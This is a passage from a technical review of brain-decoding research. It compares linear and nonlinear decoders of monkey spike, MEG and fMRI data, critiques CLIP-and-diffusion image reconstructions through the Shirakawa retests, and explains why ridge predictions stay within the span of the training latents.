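| Linear, attention | 19.4 | 62.7 | 42.8 | 89.4 |
| Hidden layer, attention | 22.4 | 69.3 | 47.8 | 93.6 |
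| LSTM | 11.0 | 37.7 | 30.2 | 73.7 |
| TCN | 17.0 | 58.3 | 44.1 | 86.6 |

The choice of loss affects accuracy most. Switching the linear map on time averages to the contrastive loss raises top-1 accuracy by 33.5 points. Adding a hidden layer and attention after that raises it by another 14.4 points.

### Why squared error does badly at retrieval

The 21.4% and the 54.9% come from the same kind of linear map on the same inputs. The spikes therefore contain enough information for a linear readout to reach the higher score. The lower score is due to training with squared error, which produced weights that are worse for telling images apart.

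When the spikes leave some doubt about the image, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the plausible embeddings. This average lies closer to the overall mean than most real embeddings do. Averaging plausible pictures pixel by pixel likewise produces a blur, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoding spatial and semantic information from large-scale visual cortical activity*.

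A prediction near the mean embedding can retrieve the wrong image even if it differs from the mean in the right direction. Suppose all embeddings share a common part of length 2. Image A, which is fairly typical, also has its own part of length 0.5. Image B is more distinctive, and its own part has length 1.5 and is at right angles to A's. The monkey sees B, and the decoder returns the common part plus a fifth of B's own part. This prediction contains nothing specific to A, but its cosine similarity is 0.96 to A and only 0.88 to B. Multiplying the image-specific part by five would make the prediction match B perfectly.

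The design of TVSD probably makes this worse, because the map is trained on responses to single showings but tested on averages over 30. If the noise in a single showing has three times the variance of the signal, the best weight for squared error is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. In the test averages, the noise variance is only 0.1 times the signal variance, and the best weight would be 0.91. The map therefore shrinks its test predictions too much, because it was fitted to much noisier responses.

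Fei and colleagues rescale their predictions before generating pictures, which partly reverses the shrinkage. Ciferri and colleagues don't mention doing this before retrieval. Subtracting the mean embedding and rescaling the squared-error predictions would show how much of the 33.5 points comes from shrinkage alone. I suspect a good part does, but the contrastive loss can also give more weight to directions that distinguish images, which rescaling can't do.

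In a later fMRI study, Ciferri and colleagues found that the loss had the same effect outside vision. When people listened to stories, top-1 retrieval of the sentences rose from 29.1% with ridge regression to 42.0% with a linear contrastive map. For music, it rose from 22.7% to 33.1%.

### Does time matter more than architecture?

Ciferri and colleagues conclude from their spike results that accuracy is "mainly driven by modeling temporal dynamics" rather than by architectural complexity. Apparently, an earlier version of the paper had a bolder title, *Simple Temporal Attention Beats Complex Decoders for Neural-to-Visual Mapping*. Their table supports only part of what they claim.

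With the contrastive loss, the hidden layer alone raises the linear map's accuracy on averages by 11.2 points, and attention alone raises it by 7.8. A point is one test image per monkey, so the order could easily change with other images. But the results don't suggest that attention matters more, and with squared error it lowers accuracy by about 2 points.

The paper also states that nonlinearity helps most in models that preserve temporal resolution. With the contrastive loss, the hidden layer adds 11.2 points to a model that uses plain averages but only 6.6 to one that uses attention.

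In another experiment, they trained a separate small network for each millisecond, and the best one reached about 30% top-1 accuracy. A hidden layer applied to the plain average over 200 ms reached 66.1%, and attention raised this to 69.3%. The plain average discards the timing of activity within the 200 ms, so nearly all the improvement over a single millisecond comes from collecting more activity, which is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on dynamics.

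The LSTM had access to the full time course but did worse than a linear map that used time-averaged activity. The paper's proposed explanation is that sequence models pass on the noise from many uninformative time points.

### How temporal attention works

Let $x_t$ be the activity at the 1,024 electrodes in millisecond $t$. The attention step computes

$$\alpha_t = \sigma(w^\top x_t + b), \qquad z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t x_t ,$$

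where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $T$ is 200. The decoder learns only 1,024 weights $w$ and a constant $b$, so attention adds very little to a linear map that already has about 524,000 weights.

The attention weight $\alpha_t$ depends on the activity it multiplies, so the "linear" decoder with attention is not strictly linear. With a single electrode, $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, an activity of 1 contributes 0.73 to the sum and an activity of 2 contributes 1.76, more than twice as much. Giving each millisecond a weight that is fixed across images would keep the decoder linear. The comparison doesn't include such a decoder, so it is unclear how much of the 7.8 points comes from emphasizing informative moments and how much from the nonlinearity.

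The plain average is also a fairly weak baseline because it uses the same window for every area and includes the first few tens of milliseconds, before the image has affected the cortex. Dado and colleagues used later windows for V4 and IT than for V1. Doing the same here might close some of the gap without attention.

### More inputs, worse predictions

With both losses, the linear map did worse on all time points than on each electrode's average, so the contrastive loss doesn't prevent it from overfitting. The map on all time points has about 205,000 inputs and about 20,000 training images. Averaging forces each electrode's 200 weights to be equal, which surely isn't exactly right but leaves only 1,024 weights to estimate for each latent dimension.

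More data should reduce this problem. Ciferri and colleagues retrained their best decoder on random subsets of the images and found that accuracy rose steeply between 100 and 5,000 images and more slowly beyond 10,000. Top-5 accuracy reached about 90% near 15,000 images, so part of the slowdown there must come from the ceiling at 100%. They also reduced the signals from the 1,024 electrodes to principal components, and accuracy rose little beyond 256 components. They ran these tests only on the decoder with a hidden layer and attention, so it is unknown whether its lead over a linear map grows or shrinks with more images.

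### A sevenfold gain from MEG

The gap is much larger in magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. In *Brain decoding*, Benchetrit, Banville and King (2023) trained a deep convolutional decoder on existing recordings from four people who looked at THINGS photographs. They report a sevenfold improvement over linear decoders. For CLIP embeddings, the deep decoder ranked the right image among the top five of 200 in 68.7% of cases, compared with 10.5% for ridge regression.

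The MEG comparison between the ridge baseline and the deep decoder changed several things at once. The ridge baseline minimised squared error on the flattened signal, which had about 49,000 inputs (272 sensors by 181 time points). The deep decoder used a contrastive loss, handled time and sensors in a structured way, and learned from all four people together. On the spike data, a linear map trained with squared error on all time points reaches 27.3% top-5 accuracy, a linear map trained with the contrastive loss on averages over time reaches 86.0%, and the best nonlinear decoder reaches 93.6%. A linear decoder can therefore achieve most of the improvement. I wouldn't expect plain averaging to work as well for MEG, where positive and negative swings cancel, but a linear contrastive decoder with a sensible treatment of time would have been a much better baseline.

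The gap was smaller in *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025), which compared ridge regression with deep decoders on eight datasets. The paper measured the correlation between predicted and true latent dimensions, a metric that suits ridge regression better than retrieval accuracy does. Deep decoders raised this correlation by a factor of 1.9 to 2.4 for EEG, 1.5 for MEG and 1.1 to 1.2 for fMRI. The authors point out that the gain was largest for the noisiest devices. But their linear EEG and MEG decoders used one time point at a time, while the deep ones used 100 ms, about 12 time points. For fMRI, both used a single scan, so some of the extra gain for EEG and MEG may come from the longer window.

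### A more controlled test of time

In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of time and nonlinearity more carefully. They recorded from two macaques viewing 1,000 photographs from 100 categories, and decoded the category from IT. They mainly used local field potentials, the slow voltages around each electrode, because these were less noisy than the spikes.

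A linear classifier given the average activity from 70 to 170 ms was correct in 24.6% of cases, and a small recurrent network given the same average was correct in 25.4%. The recurrent network reached 42.5% when it received 20 successive 10 ms bins. Shuffling the bins in time during training lowered this to 30%. The recurrent network also did best with spikes as input.

These results are stronger evidence that time matters than the attention result is, because the same network barely outperformed a linear classifier when both used averages. They don't show that reading the time course requires a nonlinear decoder, because the linear classifiers received at most two separate bins, and a linear map on all 20 would also depend on their order. The recurrent network's success is compatible with the LSTM's failure on TVSD, because the LSTM had to process 200 steps of 1 ms, and the tasks and signals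 differed.

### Decoders that draw the image directly

MonkeySee, the decoder by Le and colleagues, produces pixels rather than a latent. It places each electrode's activity at the part of the image that electrode's neurons respond to, and a convolutional network turns these maps into a picture. Training combines three losses: pixel error, differences in the features of a pretrained classifier, and a penalty when a second network distinguishes the picture from a real photograph.

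Le and colleagues scored the pictures by correlating their features with those of the originals in eight layers of the classifier AlexNet. Using five time points instead of one raised the correlations by only 0.01 to 0.05. A simpler network without the spatial maps did clearly worse, with a correlation of 0.45 in the last layer compared with 0.58 for the one-time-point version. The simpler network is also nonlinear, so the study can't show what the convolutional network adds over a linear map.

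Ciferri and colleagues compared their generated pictures with MonkeySee's by the same measure and write that theirs scored higher in all three of the deepest layers. Their table shows this for only two of the three. MonkeySee scored higher in the other, 0.58 against 0.50, and in the three middle layers. Neither decoder was better in every layer, and only one of them generated its pictures with a diffusion model pretrained on a huge collection of photographs.

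Studies of mouse V1 usually measure neurons through calcium imaging, in which cells glow more brightly when active. Sobotka, Baroni and Antolík (2025), in *MEIcoder*, had only 4,500 training images for one mouse. Their network starts from the image that an encoding model predicts will excite each neuron most. It reconstructed the test images with a pixel correlation of 0.68, against 0.57 for MonkeySee's architecture on the same data. Tests that removed parts of the decoder showed that these preferred images mattered most. For perfectly linear neurons, the preferred images are the receptive fields, and one could decode by adding them up in proportion to the neurons' activity. A flexible decoder trained on few images apparently needs some information of this kind about what each neuron responds to.

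In *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* (2026), a decoder learned a natural-scene task for mice faster after pretraining on recordings from both monkeys reaching and mice viewing images.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, trained an image network and a network for neural activity together with a contrastive loss. They retrieved the right image out of 280 in 36.8% of cases, using about 10,000 neurons per mouse. The decoder relied mainly on coarse visual structure rather than object category. The score is weak evidence about whether mouse V1 resembles any existing vision network, because the latent space changed during training to suit the neurons.

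Huang and colleagues reconstructed two-second film clips with a pretrained video generator. They compared this system with ridge regression and two deep regression decoders on 116,705 simulated neurons, whose activity came from encoding models. Pairwise identification was 59.1% for ridge regression, about 60% to 61% for the deep decoders and 92.8% for the system with the generator. The deep decoders hardly improved on ridge regression, so nonlinearity alone can't explain the generator system's higher score. On recordings from a real mouse, the generator system had no consistent advantage on pixel measures, but it did better on identification, which compares semantic features that a blurred picture mostly lacks.

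### What a gap says about the neural code

The cleanest test of nonlinearity in Ciferri and colleagues' table compares a decoder with a hidden layer to a linear map, both using the same time averages and the contrastive loss. The linear map scores 54.9%, so a good deal of information about the CLIP embedding is linearly available, but the hidden layer raises the score to 66.1%, so there is more to extract. This difference alone may not show that the neurons encode the rest nonlinearly.

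But a nonlinear decoder can outperform a linear one even if every neuron responds linearly. Suppose two electrodes both carry a latent that ranges from −1 to 1. On one trial its value is −0.8, but the monkey moves and the second electrode reads 9. A linear decoder that averages the two readings returns 4.1, while one that first clips each reading at 1 returns 0.1, which is closer because clipping limits the noise from the movement. A hidden layer might also be better at learning a typical embedding for each concept, which would help because all the test concepts appear in the TVSD training set. Benchetrit and colleagues removed the test categories from their training images, and doing the same with TVSD would show whether the 11-point gap remains.

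The gap between linear and nonlinear decoders also depends on the target. If a neuron fires in proportion to an object's width, a linear decoder recovers the width perfectly but the squared width only approximately. Decoders with an 11-point gap for CLIP could have a larger or smaller one for another network's latents.

A nonlinear decoder's failure to outperform a linear one is just as ambiguous. In the human fMRI study, adding nonlinear layers lowered retrieval performance for images, stories and music. Ciferri and colleagues suggest that fMRI makes the signal look more linear by averaging over very many neurons, and they limit their conclusion to data of that kind. The nonlinear decoder may also have done worse in the image experiment because it was harder to fit with fewer than 9,000 training images per person.

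Equal decoding scores do not determine how individual units are tuned. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) compares sets of vision transformer units whose tuning is organised either continuously or in clusters. Decoding-based similarity measures were high in both cases and did not distinguish between them.

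## Human fMRI reconstructions through CLIP and what happened when they were retested

The best-known images reconstructed through linear maps into CLIP come from human fMRI. In 2023, two groups predicted latents from voxels and passed them to diffusion models, which produced scenes that often closely resembled the photographs people had seen in the scanner. A third group retested both methods and concluded that the dataset and the generators accounted for much of the resemblance. Most of the group's tests would work just as well on spike recordings.

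### Two ridge pipelines and the dataset behind them

Both groups used the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which Allen and colleagues published in 2022. Eight people looked at photographs of everyday scenes while lying in a 7-tesla scanner, which has an unusually strong magnet. The scanner recorded up to 30,000 brain responses from each person. Participants saw each photograph up to three times, for three seconds each time, and reported whether they had seen it before. The photographs come from COCO, a public collection of captioned images.

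Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator. They fitted one linear map from voxels to the latents of the generator's VAE, which gives a rough picture. A second map predicted the average CLIP embedding of five captions of the photograph. Stable Diffusion then reworked the rough picture, guided by the predicted caption embedding. The captions themselves were not used at test time.

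Ozcelik and VanRullen (2023), in *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion*, introduced Brain-Diffuser, which uses three ridge maps to predict a VDVAE latent of 91,168 numbers, a CLIP embedding of the image (257 vectors of 768 numbers) and a CLIP embedding of the captions (77 such vectors). They fitted the maps separately for four people, each with 8,859 training images, and tested them on 982 images that all four had seen. One person had 15,724 voxels, so that person's VDVAE map alone had about 1.4 billion weights.

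VDVAE's decoder turns its predicted latent into a rough 64-by-64-pixel image. A diffusion model enlarges this image, adds noise for 37 of its 50 steps, and then removes the noise, guided by the two CLIP predictions. This much noise destroys most of the rough image's fine detail, so the detail in the final image must come largely from the CLIP predictions and the diffusion model.

### A dataset with new categories

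In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (preprint 2024, journal article 2025), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues retested both methods alongside an older one, iCNN (Shen and colleagues, 2019). iCNN uses linear regression to predict activations in the layers of VGG19, an object classifier, and then adjusts an image step by step until the activations it produces match the predictions.

All three methods did reasonably well on NSD. Brain-Diffuser captured most of the layout and meaning, and iCNN captured the main shapes. Takagi and Nishimoto's method captured the meaning, but its images looked slightly worse than those in the original paper.

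The team then turned to Deeprecon, the dataset Shen and colleagues had collected for iCNN. Its 1,200 training images are all photographs. Its test set contains photographs from different categories, as well as artificial images such as simple geometric shapes. Deeprecon had no captions, so Shirakawa and colleagues paid crowd workers to write five for each training image.

On Deeprecon, the two CLIP-based methods still produced realistic pictures, but they resembled the test images much less. Even for plain geometric shapes, the output was realistic but quite unlike the original. iCNN gave faithful reconstructions on both datasets.

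The team judged this comparison by eye. The datasets also differ in more than the new categories, since Deeprecon has about 8,000 responses per person and comes from a weaker scanner. iCNN handled the same data, which is evidence that the recordings alone are not to blame. But its developers had built it on Deeprecon, and two of them, Majima and Kamitani, also worked on the retest, so the choice of dataset may have favoured it somewhat.

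### Plausible pictures from shuffled responses

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test image and showed the one most similar to the original. To test how much this selection could achieve by itself, Shirakawa and colleagues independently shuffled each voxel's values across the NSD test images, so the resulting patterns contained no information about which image a person had seen. They first gave the shuffled patterns only to the VAE map, and then to the caption map as well. In both cases, picking the best of five still produced some convincing pictures.

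The selection uses the true image, so it adds information about the answer. Suppose the test images fall into 40 equally common kinds and each generated picture shows one kind at random. A single picture would then show the right kind in 2.5% of cases, and at least one of five would do so in 1 − (39/40)⁵ = 11.9%. Over 982 test images, that makes about 117 chance matches, more than enough to supply the examples in a figure.

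Shirakawa and colleagues also show selected examples, and they don't report how often the shuffled data gave a good picture. Their experiment therefore shows that a few good pictures are weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the real responses added nothing. Ozcelik and VanRullen had not selected their pictures in this way. Takagi and Nishimoto had already changed their procedure in a 2023 follow-up report, where they generated five pictures and showed three at random.

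Selection also became an issue in a later dispute over reconstructions of imagined pictures. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, reanalysed a 2024 study by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima that had added CLIP features and random sampling to iCNN. The study's main figures showed reconstructions from only one participant, and those from the other participants, shown in the supplement, were noticeably worse. When Shirakawa's team ran the public code on images the study had not shown, the results were poorer even for the featured participant.

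### Forty kinds of scene

The number 40 comes from NSD. Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the CLIP caption embeddings of its photographs with UMAP, a technique that reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions while keeping neighbours close together. The plot showed about 40 clusters, each of which could be described by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". Test images fell into the same clusters as training images.

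The number of clusters is approximate, because UMAP can make clusters look more separate than they are and the team counted them by eye. The team also ran a check that didn't depend on UMAP, using DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity, to find the training images closest to each test image. In NSD, these often shared the test image's layout as well as its subject, while in Deeprecon they looked substantially different from the test image.

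This overlap can make a crude decoder look precise. If the brain response reveals only that a person saw a giraffe, the map can return something like the average giraffe latent, and the generator will add grass, trees and a plausible pose. Since the giraffe photographs in NSD resemble one another, the reconstruction will probably resemble the test image. CLIP and the diffusion models were also trained on huge internet collections that probably included COCO, so some of the test photographs may have been in their training data.

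### Two tests on the predicted latents

The next two tests examine the predicted features directly, without the generator. For each NSD test image, the team compared the predicted features with the true features of that image and of all 8,859 training images. With 8,860 candidates, chance is about 0.01%. Brain-Diffuser's predicted CLIP features were closest to the right image in nearly 0% of cases. Predicted features from the middle layers of VGG19, which iCNN uses, identified the right image moderately well.

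Brain-Diffuser's score of nearly 0% means that its predictions almost always lay closer to some training image than to the image the person saw. But the test favours training images, because a ridge prediction is a weighted sum of the training latents. Each training image with a positive weight moves the prediction towards itself, and the test image has no such influence. This bias is probably smaller for iCNN, which selects voxels separately for each feature. In ordinary retrieval, where all candidates are test images, Ciferri and colleagues' ridge map from human fMRI did far better than chance, so predicted CLIP embeddings can carry some information about individual images.

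The cluster hold-out test is more informative. The team divided NSD into 40 clusters. Before decoding the test images of one cluster, such as skiing, they removed every training image in that cluster and refitted the map. As a control, they fitted a map to the same number of images without excluding any cluster. They then checked whether the predicted CLIP features were closest to the average of the right cluster, where chance is 2.5%.

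Accuracy fell substantially for every held-out cluster, often to 0%. A score below chance means the errors were systematic. The maps placed skiing pictures among their training clusters, much as a classifier would. Dado and colleagues' leave-one-class-out test in Brain2GAN was much less demanding, because categories closely related to the missing one stayed in the training set.

A simulation by Shirakawa and colleagues suggests that more data of the same kind would not solve this problem. They generated clustered latents, converted them into artificial brain responses with a linear map and noise, and fitted ridge regression to 500,000 examples. With few training clusters, the fitted map identified new examples from those clusters perfectly but none from a new cluster. When the team spread the same number of examples over more clusters, accuracy for the new cluster eventually matched accuracy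 for the training clusters. The number of clusters required grew roughly in proportion to the number of latent dimensions. The algebraic explanation for these results is output dimension collapse.

### Pictures from perfect latents

In the last test, Shirakawa and colleagues used no brain data and instead gave each generator the true latents of the test images, as if a decoder had predicted them without error. iCNN's images closely resembled the originals. The two CLIP-based methods produced the right kind of scene, but the images looked visibly different from the originals. Within Brain-Diffuser, the VDVAE latent alone produced a close match, but the images generated from CLIP features differed from the original.

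High-level features don't always lose this much. The team recovered images reasonably well from around the 11th of VGG19's 19 layers by adjusting pixels until the activations matched. With a pretrained generator to keep the results natural, they could recover images from layers as deep as the 15th.

Detail filled in by a diffusion model looks as sharp as detail that came from the brain. Shirakawa and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why this misleads people. Suppose one reconstruction in five is faithful, and all the faithful ones look realistic. If only 5% of the others look realistic, then 83% of the realistic pictures are faithful. If the generator makes 95% of the others look realistic, only 21% are. Realism was decent evidence of accuracy when realistic pictures were hard to make, but it is much weaker evidence with modern generators.

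Generators can also fail to reproduce information that the neurons carry. For *STSBENCH*, Trepka, Xia and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in MT and MST, two motion-sensitive areas, while monkeys watched short video clips. Ridge regression predicted the direction of motion with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to the true direction. When the team reconstructed the clips with a diffusion model and measured motion in the reconstructions, the similarity was only 0.44.

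### How much pairwise identification can hide

In the cluster hold-out test, predictions that landed in the wrong cluster often still scored above chance on pairwise identification, which compares the true image with only one wrong image at a time. Shirakawa and colleagues derive a formula for how well a decoder can score without recovering any detail.

Suppose a large test set consists of $k$ equally large groups, and the decoder captures nothing about an image except its group. About $1/k$ of the possible wrong images belong to the same group as the right one, and in those comparisons the decoder is correct half the time. In the remaining comparisons it is correct with probability $q$. Its expected accuracy is

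$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) q .$$

With two groups and perfect separation ($q = 1$), accuracy is 0.25 + 0.5 = 75%. A decoder that can only tell indoor from outdoor scenes could reach this. The maximum accuracy rises to 95% with ten groups and almost 99% with 40, roughly the number of clusters in NSD.

The formula applies to the CLIP scores of the three monkeys in Fei and colleagues' study, which were 0.81 to 0.82. If their test photographs form five equal groups, such as animals, food, clothes, vehicles and tools, and $q = 0.89$, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.712 = 0.81. A decoder that couldn't distinguish photographs within a group, such as a cat from a horse, could therefore have produced the published score.

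A decoder that recovers quite a lot of detail could also get the same score. If it is correct in 70% of comparisons within a group and 83.75% of those between groups, its accuracy is again 0.14 + 0.67 = 0.81. Reporting the accuracy within groups separately would show whether the decoder recovers this detail, and it requires no new recordings.

Scores also depend on which features are compared. In the 2025 reanalysis, Shirakawa and colleagues reconstructed ten imagined natural images from predicted CLIP features alone. The reconstructions looked very different from the targets, yet pairwise identification was about 75% using CLIP features and near chance using pixels. The 75% is evidence that the brain responses carried some of the images' meaning, but not that the reconstructions looked like the targets. Fei and colleagues' CLIP score has the same limitation, because unCLIP generates its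 pictures largely from a predicted CLIP embedding.

### What survives the retest

Even if Brain-Diffuser's CLIP maps mostly classify scenes, they still decode information from brain activity. A linear map can tell a giraffe from an airplane only if the brain response carries that distinction in a form that is easy to read out. Shirakawa and colleagues accept that pictures generated this way are useful for visualising decoded meaning, but they object to calling them reconstructions of what a person saw.

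iCNN's results also count against a general pessimism about linear maps. It predicts its features from fMRI by linear regression and still handled new categories and artificial shapes. The difference seems to lie in the target and the generator, since middle layers of a classifier keep most of the image and CLIP embeddings don't.

Decoding from spikes should work better than decoding from fMRI in some respects. A voxel pools far more neurons than an electrode does, so a spike decoder could pick up distinctions that fMRI averages away. The monkeys' training photographs also covered many more kinds of object. But cleaner signals don't make up for a category missing from the training set, and the usual TVSD test set has no new concepts, so it can't be used to test how those decoders would handle an unfamiliar category.

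Later tests with human raters gave mixed results. The 2025 dataset NSD-Imagery contains new recordings from the NSD participants as they saw or imagined six simple shapes and six complex scenes. Five of the scenes came from NSD images that the decoders had not trained on. Raters chose between a reconstruction from the correct brain response and one that the same pipeline had produced from a different response, so the generator's quality gave no advantage. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) collected the results from two studies in *Seeing Without Seeing*. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with chance at 50%.

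| Decoder | Seen shapes | Seen scenes | Imagined shapes | Imagined scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49 | 50 | 57 | 48 |
| iCNN | 76 | 73 | 67 | 70 |
| Brain-Diffuser | 72 | 88 | 68 | 83 |
| MindEye2 | 76 | 91 | 50 | 65 |
| MIRAGE | 81 | 88 | 74 | 83 |

Takagi and Nishimoto's method performed at chance even for scenes that people had seen. That is worse than the retest by Shirakawa and colleagues suggested, since they found that the method captured the meaning of NSD images. The small number of scenes or a difference in implementation could explain the discrepancy.

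Brain-Diffuser did much better on scenes than on shapes, as expected if it relied on familiar kinds of scene, while iCNN did about equally well on both. But Brain-Diffuser's 72% on shapes is still well above chance, so it must pick up something beyond scene categories. With only six shapes, that could be as simple as orientation or overall brightness.

MindEye2, a deep decoder, had the best score for seen scenes but fell to chance for imagined shapes. MIRAGE, a ridge decoder from 2026 that predicts both text and image embeddings, kept most of its accuracy. A simple linear map may transfer better to unfamiliar conditions, although these decoders differ in many other ways.

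The results here also depended on the choice of score. Raters correctly picked iCNN's reconstruction of a seen image about 75% of the time, while an automatic comparison of CLIP features was correct 49% of the time.

Testing outside NSD is becoming more common. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025), for example, uses both NSD-Imagery and Deeprecon.

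### Controls for a reconstruction study

Given the cluster test, researchers who test a decoder on held-out categories should remove whole families of images from the training set. For example, they could train a TVSD decoder without any animals, test it on the animal photographs, and compare it with a control map fitted to the same number of images from all categories. They should also search for near-duplicates between the training and test sets. Shirakawa and colleagues found that 37 of the 48 test scenes in a well-known fMRI dataset of film clips contained frames almost identical to training frames.

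Zhang and colleagues suggest a shuffled-input test that runs the finished pipeline on the response to a different image, with the same random seeds, and subtracts the resulting score from the score for the correct response. In the five-group example, a decoder that finds only the group would score 0.81 with the correct responses and about 0.5 with responses to randomly chosen other images, a drop of 0.31. If the substitute responses came from the same group, this decoder would still score 0.81 and there would be no drop. A decoder that captures detail would show a drop in both cases. Zhang and colleagues say the measure still needs validation.

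Zhang and colleagues checked ten studies of mental imagery, and none reported recovery from true latents, the easiest of these controls to run. One study fully reported a suitable control for the brain signal, and five partly reported one.

Scores also need to be compared with those of null models, simple predictions that ignore the brain. Trepka and colleagues used two when analyzing V4 recordings from TVSD. One always predicts the average image, and the other uses an unrelated test photograph. The researchers compared images by PSNR, which depends on squared pixel error, and LPIPS, which measures the distance between deep-network features.

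| Prediction | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average image | 12.19 | 0.912 |
| Unrelated photograph | 9.33 | 0.690 |
| Linear decoder, straight to pixels | 13.31 | 0.920 |
| Diffusion model | 10.63 | 0.589 |

The diffusion model's PSNR corresponds to about 43% more squared error than the average image has, even though only the diffusion model uses the spikes. Sharp pictures get a poor PSNR whenever their details are in the wrong place. An unrelated photograph has roughly twice the squared error of the average image, because its own differences from the average add to those of the true image.

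LPIPS has the opposite bias. On it, an unrelated photograph easily beats the linear decoder, mainly because the decoder's pictures are blurred. A fair comparison therefore uses a null model of similar sharpness. The diffusion model's sharp pictures beat the unrelated photograph on both PSNR and LPIPS. The linear decoder's blurred pictures beat the average image, which is also blurred, on PSNR but are slightly worse on LPIPS.

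## Why ridge predictions cannot leave the span of the training images

When Shirakawa and colleagues removed every skiing photograph from the training set, the refitted maps placed skiing pictures among the remaining clusters. Part of the explanation lies in the ridge formula itself. The predicted latent for a new response $x$ is

$$\hat y = \hat W^\top x = Y^\top X (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\, y_i , \qquad m = X (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} x .$$

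Every prediction is a weighted sum of the training latents $y_i$, so it lies in their span. The weights are the $n$ numbers in $m$, which depend only on the neural responses and the penalty.

In the earlier example with two neurons and three images, the latents were 2, 1 and 3. With a penalty of 1, the response (1, 1) gives the weights 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the prediction is 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.5 = 2.25, as before. The restriction to the span rules out no predictions in this example because the training latents span the whole one-dimensional latent space. It matters when the latent has more dimensions than the training images span.

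The neural response determines which point in the span is predicted, but it can't change the span. This holds whether the response is measured as spikes or with fMRI, and whether the picture is seen or imagined. Otsuka and colleagues show that it also holds for partial least squares and for kernel regression, which can be nonlinear in the neural responses. Shirakawa and colleagues named the effect "output dimension collapse".

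### An error that better spikes cannot reduce

Suppose there are two training images, with latents (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the true latent of a test image is (0.6, 0, 0.8). A ridge prediction is a weighted sum of the training latents, so its third coordinate is always zero. The best possible prediction is therefore (0.6, 0, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64 no matter how informative the spikes are.

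The neurons may still respond to the third feature. Suppose neuron A's activity is the sum of the first and third features, and neuron B's activity equals the second. The third feature is zero in both training images, so an unpenalised map assigns all of A's activity to the first feature. The test image drives A to 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and the map returns (1.4, 0, 0). This adds the third feature's 0.8 to the first feature, which doubles the squared error to 1.28.

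Most decoders also fit an intercept, which changes the formula to

$$\hat y = \bar y + \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,(y_i - \bar y) ,$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean training latent and $m$ now comes from centred responses. An intercept opens up no new directions, because the mean is itself a weighted sum of the training latents. It actually removes one, since the $n$ centred latents add up to zero and span at most $n-1$ dimensions. In the example, predictions now have to lie on the line through (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The closest point to the true latent is (0.8, 0.2, 0), and the smallest possible error rises to 0.72. With thousands of images, losing one dimension hardly matters.

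The number of neural inputs also limits the predictions. The product $\hat W^\top x$ is a weighted sum of the rows of $\hat W$, with one row per input, so ten inputs can move the prediction in at most ten independent directions, no matter how many images the monkey saw. Rescaling each latent dimension afterwards, as Fei and colleagues do, can stretch or tilt the region the predictions occupy but can't give it more dimensions.

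### The best-prediction diagnostic

Otsuka and colleagues apply the calculation in the example to real image sets. For a test image with true latent $y$, the closest point in the span is

$$\hat y^{\text{opt}} = Y^\top (Y Y^\top)^{\dagger}\, Y y ,$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, a version of the matrix inverse that still works when some latents are combinations of others. They call this point the best prediction. The line from it to the true latent is at right angles to the span, so by Pythagoras' theorem the error of any actual prediction splits into two parts:

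$$\lVert \hat y - y \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat y - \hat y^{\text{opt}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat y^{\text{opt}} - y \rVert^2 .$$

The part of the squared error inside the span, $\lVert \hat y - \hat y^{\text{opt}} \rVert^2$, can shrink with cleaner recordings or a better penalty. The part outside depends only on the images and the latent space. In the example with neurons A and B, each part is 0.64.

The best prediction requires no brain data, so researchers can compute it before an experiment and change the images if the unavoidable error is too large. The calculation also takes fairly little compute, because the matrix $YY^\top$ has one row and one column per training image and doesn't grow with the number of latent dimensions.

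Otsuka and colleagues tested the diagnostic on Deeprecon, whose 1,200 training photographs come from 150 categories. They used ridge regression in place of iCNN's usual map to predict latents made up of VGG19 features, with about a million dimensions. Error outside the span made up about 70% of the total for 50 photographs from new categories and about 40% for 40 artificial shapes. A larger error inside the span also lowers this percentage, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the training photographs covered the shapes better.

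Reducing the training set in steps to 150 images increased the unavoidable error and worsened the pictures generated from the best predictions, while the true features gave nearly perfect pictures throughout. The unavoidable error was still large in a control that replaced 50 of the training categories with those of the test photographs, so unfamiliar categories were not the only cause. When Brain-Diffuser was run on the same data, the unavoidable share of the error was even larger for its CLIP and VDVAE latents.

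A high unavoidable share, such as 70%, doesn't show that the decoder is doing nearly as well as the span allows. Suppose 65% of the squared distance between a typical test latent and the training mean lies outside the span. A decoder that ignored the brain and always returned the mean would then have an unavoidable share of 65%. Otsuka and colleagues also found that images with a large unavoidable error tended to have a large total error, but a decoder that always returned the mean would probably show the same pattern, since unusual images lie far from the mean.

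The pictures are more convincing evidence. Those generated from the best predictions contained no neural noise, yet they were about as blurred as those generated from brain activity. A smaller latent error doesn't always give a better picture, so the percentages don't measure what share of image quality was lost.

### Choosing different inputs for each latent dimension

The proof requires every latent dimension to use the same inputs. Sparse regression drops this requirement by selecting a separate subset of inputs for each dimension $k$, so the weights on the training images can differ too:

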